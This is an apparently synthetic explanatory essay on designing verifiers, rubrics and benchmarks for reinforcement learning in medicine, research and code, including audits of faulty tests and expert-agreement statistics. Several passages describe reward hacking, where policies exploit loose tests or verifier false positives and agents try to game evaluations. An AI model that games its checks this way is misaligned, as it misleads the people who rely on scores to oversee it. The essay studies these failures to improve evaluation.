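# Building verifiers for domains without ready-made checkers: what it requires and whether it is the bottleneck

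## What a verifier is and which tasks lack one

A verifier, also called a grader, is an automated procedure that takes a task and an attempted answer and returns a score or a verdict. Examples include a test suite that runs a program and reports pass or fail, a script that compares the last line of a mathematical solution with an answer key, and a language model instructed to mark an essay. Mathematics and programming already had usable checks, but medicine, law, research and writing mostly did not, so anyone who wants a verifier in those fields has to build one from written standards, expert ratings or later outcomes.

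A verifier is a function v(x, c, y) = s, where x is the task, c is the context (anything else the checker can access), y is the output, and s is the score. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) omits the context and defines a verifier that takes only the prompt and the output and returns a whole-number score from 0 to some maximum. Context can change how hard checking is, however. The essay *Rethinking Verifiability* gives the example of a competition mathematics problem with a short final answer, where checking the answer is almost as hard as solving the problem unless the checker has the answer key and can simply compare two expressions.

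The ground truth is the verdict a verifier should reproduce, and a verifier can get it wrong in two ways. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a false negative as rejecting a correct answer and a false positive as accepting an incorrect one. For example, an answer key that accepts "0.5" but not "1/2" produces false negatives, and a test suite that never tries an empty input produces false positives when the code fails only on that input.

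### Three uses

Developers use verifiers to train models, to choose among candidate outputs and to evaluate finished systems. In training, the verifier's score serves as a reward. To choose an output, a system can generate many answers to one question and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. AlphaEvolve, a Google system, runs a more elaborate search of this kind, repeatedly proposing and scoring solutions to a single open problem. In evaluation, developers and buyers use the score to judge how good a system is.

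A task can have a verifier during training but lack one when the model is in use. Developers have answer keys for their training problems but not for users' new questions, so a verifier that works very well for training may not help the model choose between two of its own answers when responding to a user.

Training a model with a verifier's scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. The model in training, called the policy, answers the same prompt several times. The verifier scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the better-scoring attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. Under GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model learns nothing from a task on which all its attempts score the same. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) illustrates this with eight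 attempts at a mathematics problem. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, there are no better attempts to reinforce over worse ones.

They also quantify the effect. When k of G attempts are correct, the strength of the update is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G. For eight attempts, that is 0.5 when four succeed, about 0.33 when one does, and zero when none or all do. If the policy solves a task with probability p, all G attempts have the same outcome with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, so a task solved 5% of the time yields no signal in about two out of three groups of eight. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would yield no signal on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates.

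An experiment in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) used 190 problems on which a small model had either always or never succeeded in 512 attempts. The reward contributed nothing to the update, which came mostly from a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. *DAPO* (2025) discards such prompts and samples others. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes a method, RL-ZVP, that tries to learn from them by building a signal from the model's uncertainty at each word, even when every reward is equal, but this signal does not come from the verifier.

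A verifier can be perfectly accurate and still useless for training if the model being trained is too weak or too strong for the task. Whether a task counts as verifiable also depends partly on which model is attempting it. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested 12 models spanning three years on one research-reproduction task. The earliest models' attempts were so far from correct that a check would have had nothing to grade, and the task would have looked unverifiable.

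### Reward models, benchmarks and proof checkers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that RLVR adapts, developers collect people's choices between pairs of outputs and train a neural network, the reward model, to predict those choices. Like a verifier, a reward model takes a task and an output and returns a score, and *Rethinking Verifiability* uses the word "verifier" for both. But a reward model predicts what raters would like, whereas a verifier should report whether the output does the job. For example, a verifier should reject an agreeable but wrong medical answer, even though a reward model may score it highly.

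*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the domains with ready checkers (symbolic mathematics, formal proofs, unit tests for code, database lookups, games with a winner). Checkers in these domains can still pass an incorrect output or reject a correct one (a false negative). The paper argues that only the first failure remains, because a deterministic check replaces the learned model. That argument does not carry over to domains without ready checkers, where the verifier is often a language model grading against a rubric (a list of weighted criteria), which reintroduces the error of a learned model.

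A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, a way of scoring them, and a rule for reporting the result. An automatically scored benchmark therefore contains a verifier, but it is defined mostly by its choice of tasks.

A formal proof checker such as Lean is an unusually strict verifier. It checks that every step of a proof follows from stated rules, so apart from bugs in the checker, it never accepts an invalid proof of the formal statement. It does not check whether the formal statement captures the intended claim. The two usually match closely for a theorem about prime numbers, but getting them to match is most of the difficulty in verifying that software does what the customer wants.

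### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five properties:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking one solution takes seconds.
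3. Scalability: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank many solutions to one problem, where a pass/fail check only sorts them into two piles.

The table applies the five to tasks before anyone has built a special checker for them. Only the code patch comes with tests. The entries are rough judgements.

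| Task | Objective truth | Fast | Scalable | Low noise | Continuous | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only the scale: a finished grid is right or wrong |
| Code patch with tests | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Noise: a bad patch can pass thin tests |
| Clinical answer | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | Speed and scale: a clinician has to read it, and another may disagree |
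| Research proposal | No | No | No | No | Partly | Objective truth first, then nearly everything else |
| Claim that a diet is healthy | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes | Speed: a trial takes years |

The sudoku's failure is mild because, as Wei points out, averaging pass/fail results over many problems gives a continuous measure. A script could also count the correct rows and columns in a wrong grid. People would call both tasks in the last two rows hard to verify, but the difficulties differ. The diet either improves health or it doesn't, but finding out takes time and money. For the research proposal, no amount of money buys a test that all competent reviewers would accept. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, another LessWrong post, compares dividing tasks into easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. One response to the post predicts that AI will automate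 the merely expensive cases much sooner than the others, which seems right as long as someone is willing to pay.

Wei's evidence for the law is weaker than the word "law" suggests. He observes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that virtually all the popular ones of the past decade have the first four properties. But he also remarks that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular, so the popular benchmarks contain hardly any hard-to-verify tasks and cannot show how much worse AI does on them. *benchmarking real work* similarly argues that existing evaluations undersample fuzzy tasks. It calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because success is hard to check.

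The law also depends heavily on the condition that a task be solvable. Factoring very large numbers is about as easy to check as a task can be, because multiplication confirms a proposed prime factorisation at once. Yet a wrong answer gives almost no hint of how to improve, and a policy that never succeeds gets the silent groups described above. Easy checking helps training when some attempts are better than others. The law is best read as a strong tendency, and the further claim that a shortage of verifiers is what limits AI progress needs separate support.

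### How much work lacks a verifier

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) tried to measure this across the US economy. The researchers took 17,951 task descriptions from a standard occupational database and had a language model set aside those that need a physical body, about 44%. The model then scored the remaining 10,045 from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions of suitability for reinforcement learning. Ease of verification averaged 5.2, above only task variability, while tangibility of the output averaged 6.6. The typical desk task therefore produces output that is easier to inspect than to verify.

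Among non-physical tasks, those where language models save time but reinforcement learning looks difficult are mostly in research, engineering and writing occupations, such as physicists, biochemists, medical scientists, editors and authors. In *What is RLVR?*, the opening of a 2026 reference book on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, Kyars calls writing "extremely unverifiable" and gives that as a reason for dictating the first seven chapters.

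Two further models ranked the occupations almost the same way as the first (correlations of 0.965 and 0.971), but all three could share a bias. The instructions also told the models to count methods plausible within five years, and asserted that subjective tasks become feasible once someone breaks them down into verifiable criteria. A score of 5.2 therefore includes credit for verifiers that nobody has built yet.

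### Work done beforehand

People can make a task easier to verify by doing part of the checking in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key, which reduces checking a mathematics problem to comparing answers, and a test suite, which saves a reviewer from reading code line by line. Sometimes this preparation covers only some of the possible answers. For the request "name a Dutch soccer player", a checker can use a list of famous players to confirm common answers but must still look up obscure ones.

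*UI-Mate* (2026), a project that trains models to operate software through its graphical interface, shows what preparing checks for many tasks involves. Each task has a starting state, a reference state in which the job is complete, and an executable check that must return 0 on the starting state and 1 on the reference state. This requirement catches broken checks, but a bad check can easily meet it. For example, if the instruction is to export a report as a PDF, a script that looks for any PDF in the folder meets the requirement but would also accept a blank PDF. *UI-Mate* therefore adds a second stage, which tests whether the check captures the instruction or only agrees with the reference, and repairs it if necessary.

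For a clinical answer or a research proposal, the equivalent preparation is having experts write down what a good one contains. This takes longer, and the experts may disagree.

### Is checking easier than doing?

Much of the optimism about verifiers rests on an intuition that checking work takes less effort than producing it. Wei's own examples only partly support this. Checking a sudoku is easier than solving it, but checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as long as adding them, and fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei also says that any layperson can quickly verify whether a site like Instagram works properly. A layperson can see that the photos load, but not whether the site leaks passwords, which is arguably more important.

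The intuition that checking a solution is easier than finding one has a basis in computer science. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most researchers believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly. But NP is defined by ease of checking, so this belief is not evidence about problems whose solutions are hard to check.

Outside that class, checking a solution can be harder than producing one. It is easy to write a program that eventually halts, such as one line that prints "hello", but no algorithm can correctly decide whether every program halts. Checking is harder here because the checker must handle any program it is given, while the person writing the program can choose a simple one.

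However, a checker need not decide every case. It can require a program that obviously halts or comes with a proof, and send back everything else. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato give this approach some formal support in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*. They show that finding true assertions about a program is harder, in a precise sense, than checking assertions that someone else supplies, although they also prove that a version of Rice's theorem, the classic limit on what algorithms can determine about programs, applies to both. The drawback of sending unclear cases back is that the checker also rejects good work that is hard to follow, but for many purposes these false negatives are acceptable.

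It helps less when the author of the work is trying to get past the checker. A program can look certain to halt but contain a hidden trick. Once somebody points to the trick, confirming it is usually easy, which is why a second reviewer, human or machine, can help so much. Confirming that no trick remains is much harder, because that claim covers every line and every possible input. Peer review takes less work than research partly because nobody expects referees to catch every error.

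A version of this problem arises when a verifier is used in training, even if the policy has no intent. Each update makes the outputs that the verifier accepts more likely, including wrong ones, so a false positive that ordinary errors would seldom produce can become the policy's usual answer. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises without the improvement it should measure.

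## Specifying what the verifier sees and what counts as good

False positives and false negatives can only be counted against a standard, so somebody has to set the standard first. For a new verifier, that means specifying six things: the task statement, the context the solver had, the evidence the verifier may consult, the part of the solver's work it sees, the criteria, and the rule for combining the criteria into one score. If the builder leaves any of these unspecified, the solver or the verifier has to guess.

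### The task, the context and the evidence

The task statement should contain every requirement that the verifier will check. Otherwise a solver can lose marks for guessing differently from the builder. Mistakes in the statement also carry over into the criteria. One chemistry question in a training set that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) built for *Rubrics as Rewards* asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The word doesn't exist and is presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers", but the language model that wrote the marking criteria assigned 4 points for explaining immulcifiers and 5 for getting the main answer right.

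Criteria can also depend on context that nobody wrote into the task. HealthBench (OpenAI, 2025) is a set of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians from many countries. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 of these conversations for Japan and compared the adapted criteria with a plain machine translation. One conversation, about acute chest pain, was originally in Brazilian Portuguese, and the translated criteria gave 9 points for telling the user to call a Brazilian emergency number. Eighteen models produced 54 responses to the Japanese version. None earned those points under the translated criteria, but 48 did under the adapted criteria, which used the Japanese number, 119.

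The problem affected much more than emergency numbers. Where the conversation had not changed, 17.7% of verdicts flipped on reworded criteria, compared with 7.3% on unchanged criteria. The 7.3% is the grader's own noise. The models' ranking stayed largely the same, so the problem would not have shown up on a leaderboard.

The verifier also needs evidence. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave their grading models only the prompt, the response and the criteria, so a grading model has to judge a criterion like "gives the correct dose" from memory. Gunjal and colleagues try to avoid this by asking for criteria that a grader can apply without specialist knowledge. For a question about a patient with severe acidosis, their criterion specifies about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours. The grader then only has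 to look for that number, but the grade depends on the number being right. The reference answer gives a calculated full correction of 780 mEq and describes 150 as a prudent start, so a strict grader would reject a response that argued for 200.

It is better for a verifier not to rely on scoring code written by the solver, because a bug or a trick in that code could raise the score. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), AI agents try to improve machine-learning models for scientific problems, and a separate agent computes each score using the benchmark's standard scoring code and data the solver never had.

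### The final product or the whole record

A verifier that sees only the final product takes little compute to run, but it gives no information about the reasoning behind that product. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, makes this point about final-answer checks and describes work that uses rubrics to penalise spurious steps in mathematical solutions that a pass/fail check would accept.

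*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives a cruder example. An agent that returned nothing passed a task, although it could neither look up information nor interpret ticket rules. Presumably the correct outcome was to leave everything unchanged, so doing nothing produced the correct final state.

Some builders split the work between two checks. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, which tests agents on 100 cases in electronic health records with 670 checkpoints. Programs check what the agent changed in the health record, and rubrics cover its reasoning and documentation. *Automating ML for Science* bases the score on the final result and has a separate auditing agent read the whole record of the run for attempts to game the evaluation. This keeps the solver's commentary on its own work out of the scoring, which seems wise because a language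 model grader might believe it.

### Reference answer, rubric or holistic instruction

There are three common ways to state what counts as good. A reference answer is a solution known to be good, which the verifier compares with the output. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that the verifier checks one by one. A holistic instruction asks only for an overall judgement, such as a rating from 1 to 10.

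Reference answers work best when there is essentially one right answer. Two good replies to a worried patient may have little in common, so the verifier has to judge which differences matter, and the reference was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, a language model drafts a rubric from the original physician's reply. Physicians then revise or remove criteria that fit that one reply too closely, and repeat this until they have no further changes.

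Rubrics make the standard explicit, so a physician can dispute a single line without reopening the rest. Gunjal and colleagues note that RLVR with an answer key is a rubric with one criterion, so rubrics also cover ordinary answer checking. But a rubric gives no credit or penalty for anything its author failed to list. A grader given a holistic instruction can catch a mistake nobody anticipated, but the instruction doesn't spell out the standard, so two graders may apply different ones without anyone noticing.

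Generic criteria such as "response is concise" don't solve this. Gunjal and colleagues applied one fixed list to every prompt, and it did worse than criteria written for each prompt because it didn't cover what each question required.

### Adding up the criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues give a formula for turning verdicts on individual criteria into a reward. Each criterion has a weight w, positive for something the answer should contain and negative for something it should avoid. The verifier sets g = 1 if the criterion holds and g = 0 if it doesn't. Then

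R = (sum of w·g over positive weights + sum of |w|·(1 − g) over negative weights) / sum of |w|

The result always lies between 0 and 1. As an example, suppose a parent asks how to treat a toddler's fever, and the rubric has three criteria:

- +5: gives the correct paracetamol dose for the child's weight
- +3: lists the signs that call for a doctor
- −4: recommends aspirin, which can be dangerous for young children

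An answer scores (5 + 4)/12 = 9/12 if it gives the right dose, leaves out the warning signs and avoids aspirin. The table adds some other answers and two other rules for combining criteria. HealthBench, as Hisada and colleagues describe it, adds the points for every criterion that holds, including negative points, and divides the sum by the maximum positive points. PhysicianBench counts a case as a success only if every checkpoint passes.

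| Answer | R | HealthBench's rule | All must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose and warning signs, no aspirin | 12/12 | 8/8 | Pass |
| Dose only, no aspirin | 9/12 | 5/8 | Fail |
| Dose and warning signs, plus aspirin | 8/12 | 4/8 | Fail |
| Dose only, plus aspirin | 5/12 | 1/8 | Fail |
| Empty answer | 4/12 | 0/8 | Fail |

The empty answer gets a third of the marks under R because it doesn't recommend aspirin. A model that always gave empty answers would therefore average 33% on rubrics like this one, and more on rubrics with heavier penalties. A reported average means little without the score of an empty answer to compare it with. HealthBench's rule avoids this problem by giving an empty answer zero.

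For training, however, the difference mostly disappears. Let P be the total of the positive weights, N the total size of the negative ones, and h the score under HealthBench's rule. Then R = (P·h + N)/(P + N). For any one prompt, R is h rescaled and shifted, so both rules rank the answers identically. GRPO, in its usual form, subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, which cancels the rescaling and the shift.

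The more serious problem is that, under both rules, an answer that recommends aspirin to a toddler scores higher than an empty one, because the points for the correct dose outweigh the penalty. For every aspirin answer to score below an empty one, the penalty has to exceed the 8 points available for good content. When rubric authors choose a penalty, they therefore have to consider both how bad the mistake is and how many points a response can earn elsewhere, a total that grows with each added positive criterion.

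An all-must-pass rule removes the trade-off but gives no partial credit, so a weak policy would fail nearly every attempt and learn little. A compromise is to add up the points but set the score to zero if the answer contains a dangerous error.

The number of criteria affects the rule too. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark of 2,500 cases, gives each case 30 criteria, partly so that a threshold on the case score means the same thing in every case. In its pilot, using fewer criteria left out core content, and using more spread the marks over minor details. Longer answers also have more chances to meet criteria, so HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 queries from clinicians, adjusts its scores for length.

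### How HealthBench and Rubrics as Rewards built their criteria

According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed HealthBench with 262 physicians across 60 countries, and it contains 5,000 conversations organised into seven themes. Gunjal and colleagues put the number of criteria at about 48,000, an average of nine or ten per conversation. Each criterion belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following. An automated grader decides whether each criterion holds.

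Even with this many experts, some of the criteria were faulty. When Hisada and colleagues checked their Japanese version, more than a third of the issues they corrected came from the original rubrics. One criterion deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions. Another awarded 7 points for advice to stop a medication, while a third deducted 10 for the same advice. Hisada and colleagues attribute this contradiction to several physicians writing criteria that nobody reconciled. The rubrics also contained duplicates, truncated sentences and clinical claims with weak evidence.

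Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, used language models instead of experts to write their training criteria. They collected 20,166 medical and 20,625 science questions with reference answers, and the models turned each into a rubric, averaging 7.5 criteria. This is much cheaper than hiring experts, but a reference answer may not contain enough to support a rubric. The reference answer to the chemistry question above is one sentence stating that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene. Only one of the rubric's seven criteria comes from that sentence. The rest come from the question's wording or the model's own knowledge.

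They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using a language model to grade its answers against the rubrics. Compared with training on a plain 1-to-10 rating, the best rubric method improved HealthBench scores by up to 31% in relative terms and scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7%. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but arguably more convincing, because that test has an answer key. HealthBench itself uses rubrics, so training on rubrics prepares a model for that kind of test, and GPT-4o-mini was the grader in both training and evaluation.

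A second experiment more directly compared the ways of stating the standard. The team trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| Source of the training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Holistic rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
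| Model-written rubric, from a reference answer | 35.9% |

In Gunjal and colleagues' results, using either a reference answer or a rubric gains about 8 points over rating with neither, and using both gains 12. The rubric format and information about what a good answer contains both help. The paper says that even its weakest rubric method significantly surpasses rating against a reference answer, but the gap is 0.3 points. Physicians' rubrics did no better than the model's, although the model had expert-approved answers to work from.

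Removing the importance labels, which set the criteria's weights, raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. Removing the "pitfall" criteria, which describe mistakes to avoid, left it at 37.2%. The 1.6-point increase may be noise, since apparently similar setups scored 35.9% in one comparison and 37.2% in another.

Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls had no effect because a model's mistakes are difficult to predict. Inconsistent wording may also have contributed. They say they phrase pitfalls as mistakes avoided, so that meeting one earns credit, but the one they give for the acidosis question begins "Does not mention the risks", which describes the mistake itself. Their weighted-sum method gives pitfalls a positive weight, so a literal grader would reward the omission. Their best method shows the grader the whole rubric and asks for one overall rating, which lets the grader infer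 what the rubric's author meant.

Omissions in a rubric are harder to fix than wrong signs. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics they analysed was for including something, which favours completeness over correctness.

### Faults where checkers already exist

Recent audits of programming and mathematics, the domains with the best checkers, found faults similar to those in medical rubrics, so these faults aren't limited to fuzzy domains like medicine.

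SWE-bench is a benchmark built from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue text and the old code and must write a fix. It isn't shown the tests that check its fix, some of which come from the code change that originally resolved the issue. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

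That review missed many faulty problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and 59.4% had material faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct code over implementation details. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the problem description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that wasn't in the description. One such problem describes a single bug, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three.

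The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because a model often failed them. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the true share could be higher because nobody audited the rest. The audit would also have missed almost all tests that accept bad code, since those show up among the problems that models pass.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, of which a review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review with five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%). The reviews differed most on tests that are too loose, which the engineers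 chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent review.

Pass rates on Pro had meanwhile reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, then at least a tenth of all tasks are both broken and passed. Loose tests explain some of these passes, and memory may explain others. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter from a project's release notes. The tests required this parameter, but the problem description did not. When a description leaves out information that the tests require, the tests can measure whether a model has seen the answer before.

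In mathematics the check itself is much simpler. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, which is either correct or not. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced on the page for the original version, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Its page for the 12 June update, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, reports errors in 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. It does not break the errors down by kind, but because the check is so simple, most of them are probably in the recorded answers or the wording of the problems.

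The faults in all these domains fall into four kinds.

| Fault | Verifier's error | In code or mathematics | In a medical rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test too narrow | Rejects good work | Tests require one unstated function name | Only "about 150 mEq" counts |
| Test too loose | Accepts bad work | Tests miss part of the requested feature | Generic criteria miss what the question needs |
| Missing information | Rejects good work | Description covers one of three bugs tested | Criterion assumes the patient is in Brazil |
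| Wrong answer | Both | An incorrect value in an answer key | Good first aid loses 8 points |

In training, tests that almost no attempt passes mostly waste computing time. Loose tests and wrong reference answers do more damage because they reward bad work.

Some of these faults are easy to find before a verifier goes into use. Scoring an empty answer takes seconds and would show that it gets a third of the marks in the fever example. *UI-Mate* runs the reference solution through the tests, which catches broken checks but can't reveal tests that are too narrow, because those were written around the reference solution and it always passes them. A builder needs a second correct solution, from someone who hasn't seen the first, to find narrow tests, and a wrong solution that looks right to find loose ones.

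## Agreement among expert raters

When there is no answer key, experts' verdicts have to serve as the ground truth. If one physician accepts a reply to a patient and another rejects it, no verifier can match both. Disagreement among experts limits how accurate anyone can show a verifier to be, so a builder should measure that disagreement before judging the verifier.

### Raw agreement and kappa

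Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It can mislead badly when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two physicians each check the same 100 answers for dangerous errors:

| | B says safe | B says dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| A says safe | 90 | 4 |
| A says dangerous | 4 | 2 |

The two physicians agree on 92 answers, but on only two of the ten that at least one of them flagged as dangerous. The high overall agreement is misleading because the purpose of the exercise is to find dangerous answers. A verifier that called every answer safe would agree with either physician 94% of the time, more often than the physicians agree with each other.

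Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for agreement that could arise by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both raters gave verdicts at random, each at their usual rates. Each physician calls 94% of answers safe, so p_e = 0.94² + 0.06² ≈ 0.887 and κ ≈ 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The verifier that calls everything safe gets exactly 0. If the 92 agreements had been split into 46 "safe" and 46 "dangerous", with the disagreements unchanged, κ would have been 0.84.

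Because kappa depends on how common each verdict is, kappas from datasets with different shares of dangerous answers are hard to compare. Publishing the full table of the raters' verdicts is safer. The problem mostly goes away when raters choose the better of two outputs shown in random order. Chance agreement is then one half, so kappa is 2p − 1, where p is the raw agreement rate.

### How disagreement limits a verifier

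Suppose one output in each pair really is better, and each rater independently picks it with probability p. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

a = p² + (1 − p)²

and therefore p = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2, assuming raters do better than chance. Agreement of 53% implies p ≈ 0.62, and agreement of 68% implies p = 0.80. A perfect judge agrees with a rater exactly when the rater is right, so it would match one of the 80% raters only 80% of the time. Anyone who used that rater's verdicts as the answer key would conclude that the perfect judge was wrong on a fifth of the pairs.

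A verifier can therefore agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other. Two raters who are each right with probability p = 0.80 match each other 68% of the time, but a perfect judge matches each of them 80% of the time. A verifier that exceeds the agreement rate between experts may just be more accurate than they are.

The calculation treats all pairs as equally hard, which is unrealistic. At the other extreme, some pairs are obvious and every rater gets them right, while on the rest every rater guesses. Agreement of 68% then means that 36% of pairs are obvious, and a perfect judge would match a rater only 68% of the time. The ceiling lies between these two cases as long as raters do no worse than chance on any pair and err independently.

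| Agreement between two raters | Kappa | Ceiling if pairs are obvious or coin flips | Ceiling if pairs are equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 0.06 | 53% | 62% |
| 68% | 0.36 | 68% | 80% |
| 77% | 0.54 | 77% | 87% |

The calculation's other assumptions can fail too. Raters who trained together may make the same mistakes, so they can all agree and be wrong, and their agreement then overstates their accuracy. Raters may also differ in skill. If their accuracies are p and q, they agree at a rate of pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The most basic assumption is that there is a true answer. If one rater prefers important projects and another prefers feasible ones, it isn't clear what a correct rating would be.

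### Research proposals

The 53% and 68% come from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark from Anthropic's fellowship programme that tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three proposals for each of 45 questions. To produce the questions, Baig and colleagues had the model infer what might have motivated 93 human-written proposals, then edited its list and added questions of their own.

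Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field rated the proposals, four to each question. Each researcher first worked alone, giving every proposal an overall score from 1 to 5 and reporting weak, medium or strong confidence for the question as a whole. The four then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements, and revised their scores.

To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. This is a sensible design, because two people who have just talked each other into the same view would otherwise count as agreeing. For proposals that answered the same question, the results were:

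| Confidence of the researcher | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The headline improvement in agreement was from 53% before discussion, at any confidence level, to 68% after discussion, at strong confidence. Discussion alone left agreement at 49%, and filtering for strong confidence alone raised it to 59%. Discussion may have helped partly by showing some researchers that they had less reason to be sure than they thought.

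The 68% comes from only 58 comparisons, so sampling error alone is about 12 points either way. The 53% comes from 328 comparisons and is hard to distinguish from chance. A range of 48% to 58% around that figure would put p anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7.

Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs on which a strongly confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points. For proposals that answered different questions, this filter raised agreement from 64% to 79%. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal had appeared in 40 of the 166 candidate pairs. That left 92 pairs covering 50 proposals, with an estimated agreement of 77%.

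Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, because in 74 of the 92 pairs the two answer different questions. To estimate the 77%, Baig and colleagues therefore drew a score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the person who set the label, and checked which score was higher. They think this slightly understates agreement, because one researcher's 3 may be another's 4. Their blog post about the benchmark also gives a more conventional estimate of 83%, but it covers only the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals.

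The best of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. That score should be compared with 77%, or a ceiling somewhat above it, rather than 100%. Even so, 60% is weak evidence of ability, because if 19 people flipped coins for 92 pairs, the luckiest would on average score about 60%. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time.

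Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs of proposals from different questions, which implies that it judged only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs correctly. Researchers and models had instructions not to judge proposals by how well they answered the question, but the models often did. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 percentage points.

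### What the filters remove

Baig and colleagues filtered pairs by one researcher's confidence and score gap. They did not filter by whether other researchers agreed, which would have made the 77% agreement circular. However, they chose those filters partly because they raised agreement in the same data, so a new group of researchers would probably agree somewhat less. The result also depends on which surplus pairs they dropped to limit repeated proposals. When they dropped these pairs at random instead of by their fixed rule, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%.

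The filters also select easier pairs. If a typical researcher is right 62% of the time, even a flawless label would match that researcher only 62% of the time. An agreement rate of 77% therefore suggests that the other researchers, who were not filtered for confidence, were also more accurate on the remaining pairs. The two-point gap also makes this likely, since telling a 2 from a 4 is usually easier than telling a 3 from a 4.

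The discarded pairs include most of the close calls and the topics on which nobody felt sure. A verifier that does well on the remaining pairs can tell a good proposal from a poor one, but it may not be able to choose between two decent ones. Best-of-N selection often requires that choice, because all the candidates come from the same model.

Filtering also changes whose judgement the benchmark represents. Three of the ten researchers gave no strong-confidence preferences after discussion, so none of their preferences could become labels. One researcher supplied about 40% of the final labels, and had supplied 110 of the 166 before the limit on repeats was applied. Confidence may partly reflect temperament, so the benchmark may somewhat overrepresent the taste of confident people.

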